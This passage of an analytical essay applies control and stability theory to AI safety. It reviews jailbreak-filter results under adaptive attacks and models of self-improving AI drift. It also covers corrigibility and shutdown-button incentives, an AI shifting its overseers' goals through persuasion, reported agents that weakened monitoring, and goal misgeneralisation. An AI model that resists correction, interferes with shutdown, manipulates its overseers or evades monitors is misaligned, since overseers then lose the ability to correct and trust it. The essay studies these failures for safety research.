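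They trained the barriers on 320 harmful requests, disguised by nine kinds of attack, and tested them on 80 other requests with the same kinds of attack. They also tried an *adaptive attack*, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model and was not used in training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Nine attacks, undefended | Nine attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
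|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

The filter worked almost perfectly against the familiar attacks. The adaptive attack was harder to stop, and the results depended heavily on the model. Llama 2 remained well protected, but the attack still succeeded on Gemma about half the time, with wide variation between training runs.

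A stronger correction blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 3 per cent. It also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 29 to 77 per cent and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 56 to 38.

At the default strength, the side effects were mostly small. General knowledge scores changed by less than two points on all four models, as did mathematics scores on three. But Qwen2's mathematics score fell from 25 to 13, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the method preserves utility.

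BarrierSteer can also combine several barriers. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 risk categories. Qwen2 gave harmful answers 22.8 per cent of the time without a filter, 4.7 per cent on average with a single barrier, and 0.9 per cent with all 14. A barrier trained on one kind of harm evidently helps against others too.

In these tests, another classifier labeled answers as harmful based on the finished text rather than the activations. This makes it a useful check on the barriers, but it may also miss some kinds of harmful answers. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee applies to activations rather than text, and that it depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended property.

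### What a bounded score is worth

These results support a practical case for barrier filters. If a classifier recognises most harmful answers, keeping its score low prevents most of them without retraining the model. The filter also separates the claim that the score stays below the threshold from the claim that a low score means little harm. When OpenAI included the boat race in its benchmark, it assumed without saying so that points would reflect racing. With a barrier filter, the corresponding assumption is that a score below the threshold means little harm, and others can test it because the classifier and threshold are specified.

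Miyaoka and Inoue also point out that if someone discovers a problem with the data behind a filter, the operator can switch the filter off and correct it while the service keeps running. But they admit that designing a good score is about as hard as designing a good reward for training a model.

Bounding a toxicity score does not rule out harmful plans, because they can be politely worded. A fraudster's instructions for gaining an elderly person's trust may contain only kind words, while a victim's account of abuse may score as toxic because it quotes the abuser.

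Minimal correction can make this weakness worse. Suppose we describe a reply by two numbers from 0 to 1, the rudeness r of its wording and the harmfulness p of its plan. Suppose the classifier learned from examples in which the two usually went together, and its score is

0.8·r + 0.2·p.

A rude reply with a harmful plan has r = p = 1 and a score of 1. The smallest change that lowers the score to 0.5 reduces r to 0.41 but p only to 0.85. The filter mostly cleans up the language because that satisfies the condition with the least change to the reply. A polite reply with the same plan scores 0.2, so the filter does not change it.

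BarrierSteer is less exposed to this problem because its training examples are harmful answers rather than rude ones. But any learned score makes some mistakes, and people can search for them. On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped all the familiar attacks but only about a quarter of the adaptive attacks that worked on the undefended model. A similar search could happen by accident if a developer trained a model to need fewer corrections. The number of corrections would fall whether the model learned to do less harm or to do harm in ways that the classifier misses.

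### The specification as a separate task

Supporters of *guaranteed safe AI*, an approach researchers set out in 2024, have a reply to this objection. The approach combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world, a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. On this view, a poor toxicity score is a poor specification, which people can work on directly and which doesn't invalidate the proof.

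The reply is good but incomplete. The three-part scheme also shows that the toxicity filters lack a world model in the scheme's sense, because they limit a property of the text rather than its effects. A specification about effects could rule out the courteous blackmail letter because of what it would make the recipient do. But to check this, the verifier would need a world model that predicts how people respond to letters, and an error in that model would be as damaging as an error in the toxicity score.

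The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach since 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), by programme director Ammann, sets out the programme's current aims. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over finding and checking proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". The document includes barrier functions as one kind of certificate.

Ammann wants tools that help people state goals they find hard to put into words, and tools that search a specification for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For a toxicity score, this search might involve writing hundreds of polite but harmful replies and looking for those with low scores. Each low-scoring reply would be a counterexample to the specification, even if the filter's proof were correct. The search can improve the score a great deal, but it can't show that no counterexamples remain.

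The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. ARIA (2025) also dropped a plan to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning the approach needs, because it expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the same abilities soon. It moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

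The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and Ammann also mentions balancing electricity grids. Specifications are easier to write in these fields. Engineers can state a grid's permitted frequency range in hertz and measure whether the grid stays within it, but they have no unit for the harm a conversation does.

People may also disagree about what a specification should permit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a call for economists, lawyers and political scientists to work on how society could govern these systems through collective decisions. Ammann hopes the resulting specifications will be close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. Even setting a toxicity threshold involves this kind of choice, because a lower threshold blocks more abuse but also more accounts of abuse from its victims.

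## Feedback control for AI systems that keep changing

Engineers design toxicity filters and activation caps for models with fixed weights. If a system keeps learning after its release, or helps to train its successor, it can change so much that these controls no longer work. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, each version of an AI system builds a more capable one. Unlike drift within a conversation, which ends with the conversation, a change in the weights affects everything the system does from then on.

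In February 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed treating the alignment of self-improving AI as a feedback control problem. Many older arguments assume that developers must give such an AI exactly the right values at the start, because small errors will grow and nobody will be able to correct them later. Millidge compares this to a space agency that aims a rocket at Mars but has no plan to correct its course after launch. Turbulence and uneven thrust push the rocket slightly off course, and it misses by millions of kilometres. The agency's physicists correctly calculate that no launch angle could ever be precise enough, and they conclude that nobody can reach Mars. Real spacecraft get there because they measure and correct their course on the way.

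As an invented example, suppose each round of self-improvement multiplies any deviation from the intended values by 1.5. After 20 rounds a deviation has grown about 3,300-fold, so developers who want to end within 0.1 of the target must start within 0.00003 of it. If they instead measure the deviation after every round and remove half of it, each round multiplies it by only 0.75, and even a starting deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.003 over 20 rounds. If every round also adds a fresh error of up to 0.02 before the correction, the deviation eventually stays at or below about 0.04.

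The developers don't need to know the factor of 1.5 either, since removing half the deviation works for any factor below 2. Millidge also points out that a controller can be much simpler than the thing it controls. A thermostat works without a model of the air currents in the room, so people or weaker AI systems might be able to correct a much more capable AI system. The starting point still has to be roughly right, because feedback can't correct an initial error that is too large, such as a rocket launched straight at the ground. Millidge thinks some current models, such as Claude, may already be close enough.

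### What the loop needs

Developers would need sensors for misalignment. Millidge suggests behavioural tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, simulations, and interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal activity. AI developers have an advantage over rocket engineers because they can record every weight and activation. Measuring a system's values from those records is much harder, and Millidge expects it to require significant advances in interpretability.

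They would also need ways to move the system back, such as further training, steering its activations or editing its weights. These tools can be imprecise, but they have to push in the right direction. The attempt to make a small Llama model more conscientious would fail this requirement, because it made the model comply with far more harmful requests. The tools must also be able to correct the system's values whichever way they drift.

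Corrections must arrive quickly. Let e(t) be the deviation after round t, and suppose a correction removes 80 per cent of the measured deviation. With a fresh measurement, a deviation of 1 falls to 0.2 and then to 0.04. If the measurement is two rounds old, the rule becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.8·e(t−2).

A deviation that had held steady at 1 now swings to −1.56 after four rounds and to 2.15 after eight, and the swings keep growing. To fix this, Millidge proposes pausing the system after each round until the tests are finished, an option that rocket engineers don't have.

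The last requirement is a target and a way to compute the distance from it. Nobody has either for human values in general. Some readers of the proposal objected that control theory therefore adds little, because anyone who could compute the distance could train the network to reduce it. That goes a little too far, since each round would still bring new disturbances and delays. But they are right that feedback can't make up for a bad measurement. In the example with the factor of 1.5, if the sensor always reads 0.1 too low, the deviation left after each correction settles at 0.2.

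### SAHOO and its reference point

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with most of these parts. A language model, Qwen3-8B, answers a question, receives a prompt based on an evaluation of its answer, and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. The paper describes each round as producing an improved model, but the improvement comes from prompting rather than retraining the weights, so the experiment is a mild version of self-improvement.

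The main sensor is the *Goal Drift Index*, a weighted sum of four differences between the current answers and the original ones:

GDI = 0.38·(meaning) + 0.29·(distribution) + 0.21·(structure) + 0.12·(vocabulary).

The difference in meaning is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two answers. The distribution term compares recent answers as a group with the baseline. The structure term compares features such as length and number of lines, and the vocabulary term compares word frequencies. For example, if the four differences are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the index is 0.32.

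Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 on 18 calibration tasks of three rounds each, using expert labels for answers that had drifted substantially. The loop stops when the index passes the threshold. It also stops when quality levels off, when a fall in quality becomes too likely, or when an answer fails to satisfy any of its explicit constraints. The main test had 63 tasks of each type.

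| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Quality rose in all three areas while average drift stayed below the threshold. However, Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the safeguards, so nobody can tell how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 91.5 per cent and 27.5 per cent.

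The index measures drift from the first version of the model rather than from the previous round. This improves on the stability condition that Ullrich and colleagues proposed, which a system can satisfy while moving a small step in the same direction every round. But it also makes the first version the standard for all later ones. If the model's first answer repeats a popular misconception, the index stays at zero as long as later versions repeat it and rises when one corrects it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that with a misaligned baseline, their framework measures drift from misalignment.

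The truthfulness tasks show the limits of the index. Average drift was well below 0.44, yet the explicit constraints caught 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. The quality scores depended on reference answers that the experimenters already had. Most of the loop's information about the goal came from these constraints and answers, which are easy to supply for programming and school mathematics. Sahoo and colleagues say that many ethical properties are hard to specify this way, and that human oversight may stop working for very capable or deceptive systems.

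### A gap that never closes

Even with a correct reference, a loop of this kind may never bring drift back to zero. In a simplified model, Sahoo and colleagues suppose that expected drift Δ follows

Δ(next round) = L·Δ + L·μ,

where μ is the average gain in quality per round and L, a number below 1, relates changes in quality to drift. Drift then settles at L·μ/(1 − L). With L = 0.8 and μ = 0.1, it settles at 0.4. That is just below the alarm threshold, so the loop would tolerate this drift indefinitely.

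*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, June 2026) derives a similar gap for the goals of AI systems. It starts from the premise that facts about the world can correct a false belief, but there are no such facts about what a system ought to want. Goals therefore change only when somebody corrects them or when the environment rewards some goals more than others.

Let k be the average goal of a population of AI systems, reduced to a single number, and k* the intended goal. Then

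k̇ = −c(k − k*) + p,

where c is the strength of correction and p is the pull of the environment's rewards. Setting k̇ to zero gives the resting point

k = k* + p/c.

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the average goal settles 0.2 away from the intended one and stays there.

The resting point is asymptotically stable, with V = (k − k* − 0.2)²/2 as a Lyapunov function. The system returns to the same wrong goal after any disturbance. A function centred on the intended goal, (k − k*)²/2, would fail the test and expose the error, as with the mistyped reactor, but only a designer who already knows k* can write that function.

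To see where p comes from, suppose half of the population's resources belong to systems with goal −0.5 and half to systems with goal 0.5, and that the growth rate of a system's resources rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in its goal. The second group's share then rises at a rate of 0.1, and so does the average goal, although no individual system's goal has changed. In Qian's general formula, p is the variance of goals in the population multiplied by the slope of the rewards.

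Doubling the strength of correction halves the gap, but no increase in strength removes it entirely. Changing the rewards so that they no longer favour the wrong goals makes p zero, which closes the gap even when correction is weak. Qian concludes that developers and regulators should fix incentives before they spend more on oversight.

Stability analysis does help when the pull grows with the deviation. Suppose the pull is 0.1 + 0.3(k − k*). If c is above 0.3, the gap settles at 0.1/(c − 0.3), which is 0.5 for c = 0.5 and 2 for c = 0.35. If c is below 0.3, the gap keeps growing. An engineer who checked only for stability would reject a system with c below 0.3 but approve the one with c = 0.35, despite its gap of 2.

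Experiments have not supported the formula. It assumes that the population keeps a steady spread of goals, but correction pulls all the goals towards the same point, so something must keep creating new differences. The spread collapsed in all 72 runs with populations of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents clustered around particular behaviours and switched between them abruptly, instead of shifting gradually as the formula predicts. Qian has since restricted the result to its "mathematical scope". In an exploratory comparison, reducing the reward for the wrong goal switched every run to the intended one, while stronger correction had no effect. This fits Qian's advice about incentives, but not the equation behind it.

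The equation still describes any single system under a steady push. For example, a company might keep correcting a chatbot for flattery while its users keep rewarding flattery with high ratings. Millidge mentions adding a term that accumulates the error over time, which fixed the reactor's offset. It would also remove the chatbot's remaining error if the push were constant and the sensor accurate.

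### A pull towards the old goal

So far the push has come from outside. A system may also pull back towards what it was before the correction. As an illustration, give it a second restoring pull of strength m towards an old goal k₀:

k̇ = −c(k − k*) − m(k − k₀).

It comes to rest at the weighted average

k = (c·k* + m·k₀)/(c + m).

With c = 1, m = 3, k* = 0 and k₀ = 1, this is 0.75, so the developers have moved the system a quarter of the way to the intended goal.

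The resistance improves a common measure of stability, the rate at which disturbances shrink. That rate is c + m = 4, compared with 1 for a system that doesn't resist. A test that scores systems by how quickly they recover would therefore rank the system that ignores most of its developers' corrections higher.

Stronger correction can bring the system closer to the target. With c = 27 it rests at 0.1, but each pull now has a strength of 2.7, up from 0.75. If the correction stops, the system starts moving back towards its old goal more than three times as fast as it would from 0.75.

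Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, looked for a pull of this kind in language models. They use *elasticity* to mean a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text.

In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on example answers and saved a copy after each third of the data. Each copy then answered new questions. They trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, which they called the forward direction, and the later copy on the earlier one's answers, the backward direction. They compared the training losses, where a lower loss means the model fits its new examples more easily.

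For the first two copies of Llama 2 7B, trained on a general set of instructions, the loss was 0.159 going backward and 0.202 going forward. The loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This is indirect evidence of a pull, because the two directions use different texts and some texts are easier to predict than others.

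The second experiment tested how well good behaviour lasts under further training on bad examples. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but a small number of bad examples made them deteriorate faster, and they ended up worse than models trained on fewer good examples. The decline was steep at first, then levelled off.

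The effect grew with scale. Larger Qwen models (of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) dropped faster at first, and so did TinyLlama versions with more pretraining. These models are small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues did not follow elasticity through the whole of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

Ji and colleagues attribute the effect to the amount of data. In an idealised setting that treats training as data compression, they prove that training on new data changes a model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as alignment training, the fit to the alignment data would degrade roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring much further.

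The equation with two pulls reproduces the faster initial drop, but not the whole result. Because the equation has only one variable, its paths can't cross, so a system that starts closer to the intended goal stays closer. In the experiment, the paths did cross. Two models with the same safety score can therefore respond differently to the same further training, so a developer who monitors only the score is missing part of the system's state.

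*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, reports that training examples with large gradients trigger the reversion most. These are the examples where an aligned model's predictions differ most from the answers in its new training data. Developers who update a model repeatedly might therefore reduce the reversion by choosing their data carefully.

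### Goals that resist correction

A spring resists force without having goals, and elasticity may not involve goals either. A system that plans ahead could also resist change because of its goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to protect their *utility functions*, the rules that rank outcomes by how good they are for the system. In an example from *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

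A system that judges every option by its current goal will judge a change of goal the same way, and a future self with a different goal will usually do less for the current one. This argument doesn't assume that the system fears change. However, a system that expects to be shut down may accept a partial change of goals as better than shutdown, and one that is short of resources may sell its goals to an advertiser.

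Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* how to build a system without this incentive. They call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It also must not deceive or manipulate them, must repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage, and must build only successors that are corrigible too. An agent that knows its programmers intended a different goal isn't automatically corrigible, because switching to that goal would still be a loss by the standard of its current one.

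Their test case is a shutdown button. The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary rewards if nobody presses the button and a reward for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the size of the second reward. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after a press is worth 4, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone is worth

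0.5·10 + 0.5·4 = 7.

If the agent can reduce the probability of a press to 0.1 by giving up 1 unit of reward from its work, interfering has an expected reward of 0.9·9 + 0.1·4 = 8.5, so it interferes. Raising the reward for shutdown to 16 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone then has an expected reward of 13, but provoking the programmers until the probability of a press is 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.1·9 + 0.9·16 = 15.3, so an agent might deliberately do harm to get itself switched off.

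At a reward of exactly 10, both kinds of interference lose. The agent is now indifferent to the button, which also means that it has no reason to repair a broken one. None of the designs in the paper met all the requirements. (Researchers have since proved that some idealised agents satisfy similar requirements under stated conditions.)

Soares and colleagues also object to simply overpowering an agent's resistance. They write that if a toaster burns bread, one shouldn't fix it by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil. They consider it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". The example with c = 27 is like that toaster, because it rests close to the intended goal only as long as the correction holds.

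### Optimisation as return to a target

The conflict between stability and correction becomes clearer in Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which defines optimisation in terms very close to those of stability theory. An *optimising system* is one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Flint deliberately leaves minds and intentions out of the definition.

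One of Flint's examples of an optimising system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimising system, but a fence can stop it. A robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence. The ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance, so Flint counts them as a stronger optimising system. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

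Under this definition, a human correction can count as another disturbance. If people decide that the ball should stay halfway up and build a fence there, a capable robot will carry the ball over it. The robot only has to treat the fence like any other obstacle to its task, and it needs no wish to protect its goal. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had worked around restrictions or weakened the monitoring meant to constrain them.

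But Flint also describes *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory can give it a new destination for the ball, which it then pursues just as reliably. The robot withstands disturbances to the ball but not to the part of its memory that stores the destination. Such a system can be both stable and correctable, like a reactor with a movable set-point. Stability and correctability conflict when the system also undoes changes to its stored goal.

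A robot that only moves balls cannot protect its memory. A more capable one might notice that changes to its memory prevent it from finishing its task, and start guarding against them. It would then be more robust by Flint's measure, because it would withstand disturbances along more dimensions. A general requirement that AI systems become more robust could reward this change unless it specifies which disturbances they should not resist.

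Developers can test for this by changing the target, waiting for the system to follow, and then stopping the correction. In the equation with two pulls, a system with m = 0 stays at its new goal, while a system with m = 3 returns to its old goal. The test could still miss a system that hides part of its state.

### People as part of the loop

Supporters of feedback control can reply that this conflict comes from drawing the system's boundary in the wrong place. The loop formed by the AI and the people who correct it should be stable, with the intended goal as its set-point. A human correction is then part of the restoring force, and the disturbance is whatever moved the AI away from the goal.

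Flint's definition supports this view because it applies to whole systems. In another of his examples, builders, materials and a blueprint form an optimising system. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Developers and their AI could form a similar system, with well-behaved AI in place of the finished house. The equation with two pulls also supports this view. The whole loop fails the stability test around the intended goal of 0 because it comes to rest at 0.75. If a loop converges to the intended goal after every relevant disturbance, any resistance in the AI has been too weak to prevent it.

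The reply is sound, and it is the best version of Millidge's proposal, but it requires the proof to cover people as well as the AI. The model must include how quickly people notice a problem, whether they interpret it correctly, and whether they still have the power to act. The FAA also relied on people in the loop after the Lion Air crash, and its assumptions about how pilots would respond proved too optimistic.

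People differ from a blueprint in another way, because the AI can change what they want. Let h be the goal that people currently hold and k the AI's goal. People correct the AI at strength c, and the AI influences people at strength n:

k̇ = −c(k − h),  ḣ = −n(h − k).

The disagreement k − h shrinks at a rate of c + n, so the two always converge. Since n·k + c·h never changes, they meet at

(n·k(0) + c·h(0))/(n + c).

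If people start at 0 and the AI starts at 1, with c = 1 and n = 3, they meet at 0.75. The loop is stable and the AI does what people now want, but people have moved three quarters of the way to the AI's original goal. A monitor that measured only the disagreement would report complete success. Without the AI's influence (n = 0), they would meet at 0, where people started.

Developers could guard against this by recording the target before the AI starts to change, or by consulting people who have had no contact with it. But a fixed target would also preserve the developers' mistakes, and good advice changes people's minds too. In the equation, n is the same whether the AI persuades people with sound reasons or with flattery. To tell these apart, someone would have to check what the AI told people and whether it was true.

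## Which failures a stability constraint can detect

When an AI system persuades people to adopt its goal, disagreement shrinks, so a monitor that measures only disagreement misses the failure. Several of the earlier failures went undetected in a similar way. Together, they suggest that a stability constraint detects a failure only if the failure changes a quantity the constraint measures, relative to a correct reference, and early enough for somebody to act.

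In the crash near Amsterdam, a limit on airspeed would have detected the problem, but a limit on the autothrottle's output would not. In the reactor example, the thermometer was correct but the reference temperature had been mistyped. Timing also matters, since an alert set at the speed the Amsterdam crew had selected would have sounded 24 seconds before the stall warning.

| Failure | Can a stability constraint detect it? | Condition | Case |
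|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway or oscillation | Yes | The model includes the growing quantity and whatever feeds it | Two bots that priced a textbook at 24 million dollars |
| Drift from a good reference | Yes | The constraint measures distance from the reference, not only the latest change | Chatbots that left their usual character |
| False measurement | Sometimes | The controller's commands pile up, or a second sensor disagrees | Ethiopian 302, where the trim ran away; the Lion Air sensor error lets the toy model settle |
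| Wrongly specified goal | Rarely | A limit on something else happens to catch it | The boat that circled for points |
| Goal learned wrongly from a correct reward | Only in a new setting | Someone measures the distance to the intended target there | A game program that ran past its coin |
| Harmful equilibrium among several systems | Not by itself | Someone supplies an outside estimate of the right outcome | Pricing programs that settled on high prices |
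| Resistance to correction | Yes, with a special test | The tester moves the target, waits, and then stops correcting | The equation with two pulls |
| Single irreversible act | Not by testing convergence | A limit on risk covers the whole task, and someone has defined the act as harmful | Agents that can delete files |

Each verdict in the table is based on a few cases, some of them toy models, so the table is a guide to what to check and doesn't give measured detection rates.

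### When the instability is the harm

Electricity grids provide clear examples of harm caused by instability. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the blackout of the western American grid in August 1996. A power oscillation on the lines between Oregon and California grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in roughly 70 seconds, doubling about every 12 seconds.

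Engineers use the *damping ratio* to measure how quickly such swings die away. At 8 per cent, each swing is about 40 per cent smaller than the last. At 2 per cent, it is 12 per cent smaller, and below zero the swings grow. The loss of two lines had cut the ratio from about 8 to 2 per cent, so an alarm set at 3 per cent would have sounded while the swings were still dying away.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was more complicated, because operators had just damped two oscillations when the voltage ran away. About 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of the official investigation. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators.)

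To damp the oscillations, operators reconnected about ten lines and reduced exports to France. Both steps raised the voltage because they reduced the load on the lines already in use (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). A heavily loaded line lowers the voltage by absorbing *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work, while a lightly loaded line can produce reactive power and raise the voltage.

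The sequence below combines damping estimates from Venkatasubramanian and colleagues with measurements from the investigation, including those in ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

| Time | Oscillations | Voltage and generation |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | 0.63 swings a second; damping rises from near zero to about 6% | Low at times, so operators disconnect some reactors (coils that hold voltage down) |
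| 12:19–12:22 | 0.2 swings a second; damping rises from near zero to about 4% | Low at times, then rising but within limits |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Damped | Voltage rises quickly as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Damped | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW; the grid there is at 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16–12:33:17 | – | Plants producing about 1,650 MW trip |
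| 12:33:19 | – | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |

An alarm for low damping would have sounded during both oscillations and then cleared about ten minutes before the voltage began to rise uncontrollably. An alarm for high voltage on the transmission grid would have sounded late, because Spain's limit there was 435 kilovolts and the reading at the first trip was 418.

The transformer tripped because a protective relay measured a different voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) point out in *The Iberian Blackout* that such relays respond to the voltage inside a plant or behind its connection to the grid, which control rooms generally don't monitor.

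Each trip then made the next more likely, because the plants had been absorbing reactive power. Suppose that a rise of 1 kilovolt trips plants whose loss raises the voltage by another g kilovolts. The total rise is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …,

which comes to 2 kilovolts for g = 0.5 but grows without limit for g = 1.2. A stability analysis can find this runaway only if its model includes the relays.

There was also very little time. Only 22 seconds passed between the first trip and the loss of synchronism. At 12:32 operators had connected about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity, and they couldn't switch on the rest by hand quickly enough. Even the official criteria for classifying incidents missed the early signs. They count high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to the section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the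 voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, and none of the oscillations breached a criterion either. (These criteria grade incidents afterwards and aren't meant as alarms.)

A constraint on the right quantity might have given a warning. Albustami and Taha's method predicts the voltage at every relay after each possible event and checks whether the relay would trip before the grid's controls could respond. In simulations, including one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism on a 2,000-node grid, it flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relays' time window.

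Improving a different kind of stability would not have been enough. According to the final report, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, even much more inertia, which slows changes in frequency, would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. ENTSO-E calls the response to the oscillations successful, but EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found damping close to zero during the oscillations and considered the response relatively ineffective. They may have looked at different moments, since the other damping estimates also start near zero and rise later.

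### Leaving a steady state

The blacked-out grid was at an equilibrium, with no voltage and no oscillations, and operators had to get it out of that state. Spain restarted with power from France and Morocco, and later with *black starts*, in which a power station starts without any outside supply. Portugal began with black starts at two plants.

This case tests the claim that stability is necessary for safety. If a rule had required the grid to return to its current state after every disturbance, restarting the first generator would have counted as a disturbance to be reversed. Stability around the current state is therefore not necessary for safety, and here it would have been harmful. Boundedness is still necessary, because voltage and frequency have to stay within limits while operators reconnect each area. Convergence can also be a reasonable requirement if the reference is a working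 grid, although progress may not be steady, because operators may have to disconnect a newly connected area and try again if it overloads a generator.

### A settled output and a growing state

A constraint can also miss a failure because the output doesn't reveal the whole state. Consider a machine with two state variables and one sensor:

ẋ₁ = −x₁,  ẋ₂ = 0.5·x₂,  y = x₁.

If both variables start at 1, the output y = exp(−t) decays to zero while x₂ grows as exp(0.5·t). Suppose the machine breaks when x₂ reaches 100, which happens after about 9.2 units of time. By then the output has fallen to 0.0001, so anyone watching only the output would have seen it improve until the machine broke.

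A system is *observable* if its inputs and outputs determine its state. This machine isn't, because it gives exactly the same output for ever whether x₂ starts at 1 or at 0. As Brcic and Yampolskiy note, no amount of data can recover information that a measurement has already lost. A different sensor can. If it reads y = x₁ + x₂ instead, then ẏ = −x₁ + 0.5·x₂, and adding the two equations gives

x₂ = (y + ẏ)/1.5.

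An engineer can now work out the hidden variable from the output and its rate of change.

Qwen's position on the Assistant Axis resembled the first sensor, because it returned to the normal range while an earlier instruction was still affecting the model's answers. Developers can record all of a model's activations, but they still need to find the combination that corresponds to x₂. An outside auditor who sees only the conversation may lack the necessary information.

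### A correct reward and a wrong target

A tester can know a program's complete state and still not know what it will pursue in a new setting. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a program that learned from a correct reward remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong target. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play a platform game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin.

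Unlike the boat that circled for points, this program had a correct reward. It failed because reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training.

For example, the program might start at position 5 in a corridor that runs from 0 to 10. In training the coin is at 10 and the program walks right, so its distance from the coin falls from 5 to 0. This distance is a Lyapunov function for the intended goal. If the coin is at 0 instead, the program still walks right, and its distance from the coin rises from 5 to 10. Its distance from the right-hand wall falls as steadily as before, and if a tester pushes it back two steps, it walks right again. A stability test would therefore find the behaviour just as stable as in training.

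A certificate based on the distance from the coin detects the failure only if someone checks it with the coin in a new place, because it would pass on the training levels. In a game, testers can easily think of moving the coin. But a language model learns from such a wide range of tasks that nobody can list all the features that happened to occur together, so testers may not know what to change.

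Developers can make misgeneralisation less likely by training differently. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one training level out of 1,000. A program that always goes right loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward, but it may lose all of its reward in that level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that a program with nearly the best average reward can still misgeneralise. In their setting, a program avoids this if it minimises its worst *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward in a level. In experiments with simple grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. Like a stability test, this approach needs some levels that separate the two goals.

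### Violations on the way to convergence

A system may converge to the right target and still do harm before it gets there. For example, take

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 20·x₂,  ẋ₂ = −2·x₂.

The equilibrium at zero is asymptotically stable. But x₁ rises to 5 before it falls back if the system starts with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. If values of x₁ above 3 are dangerous, a proof of convergence would not rule out the danger.

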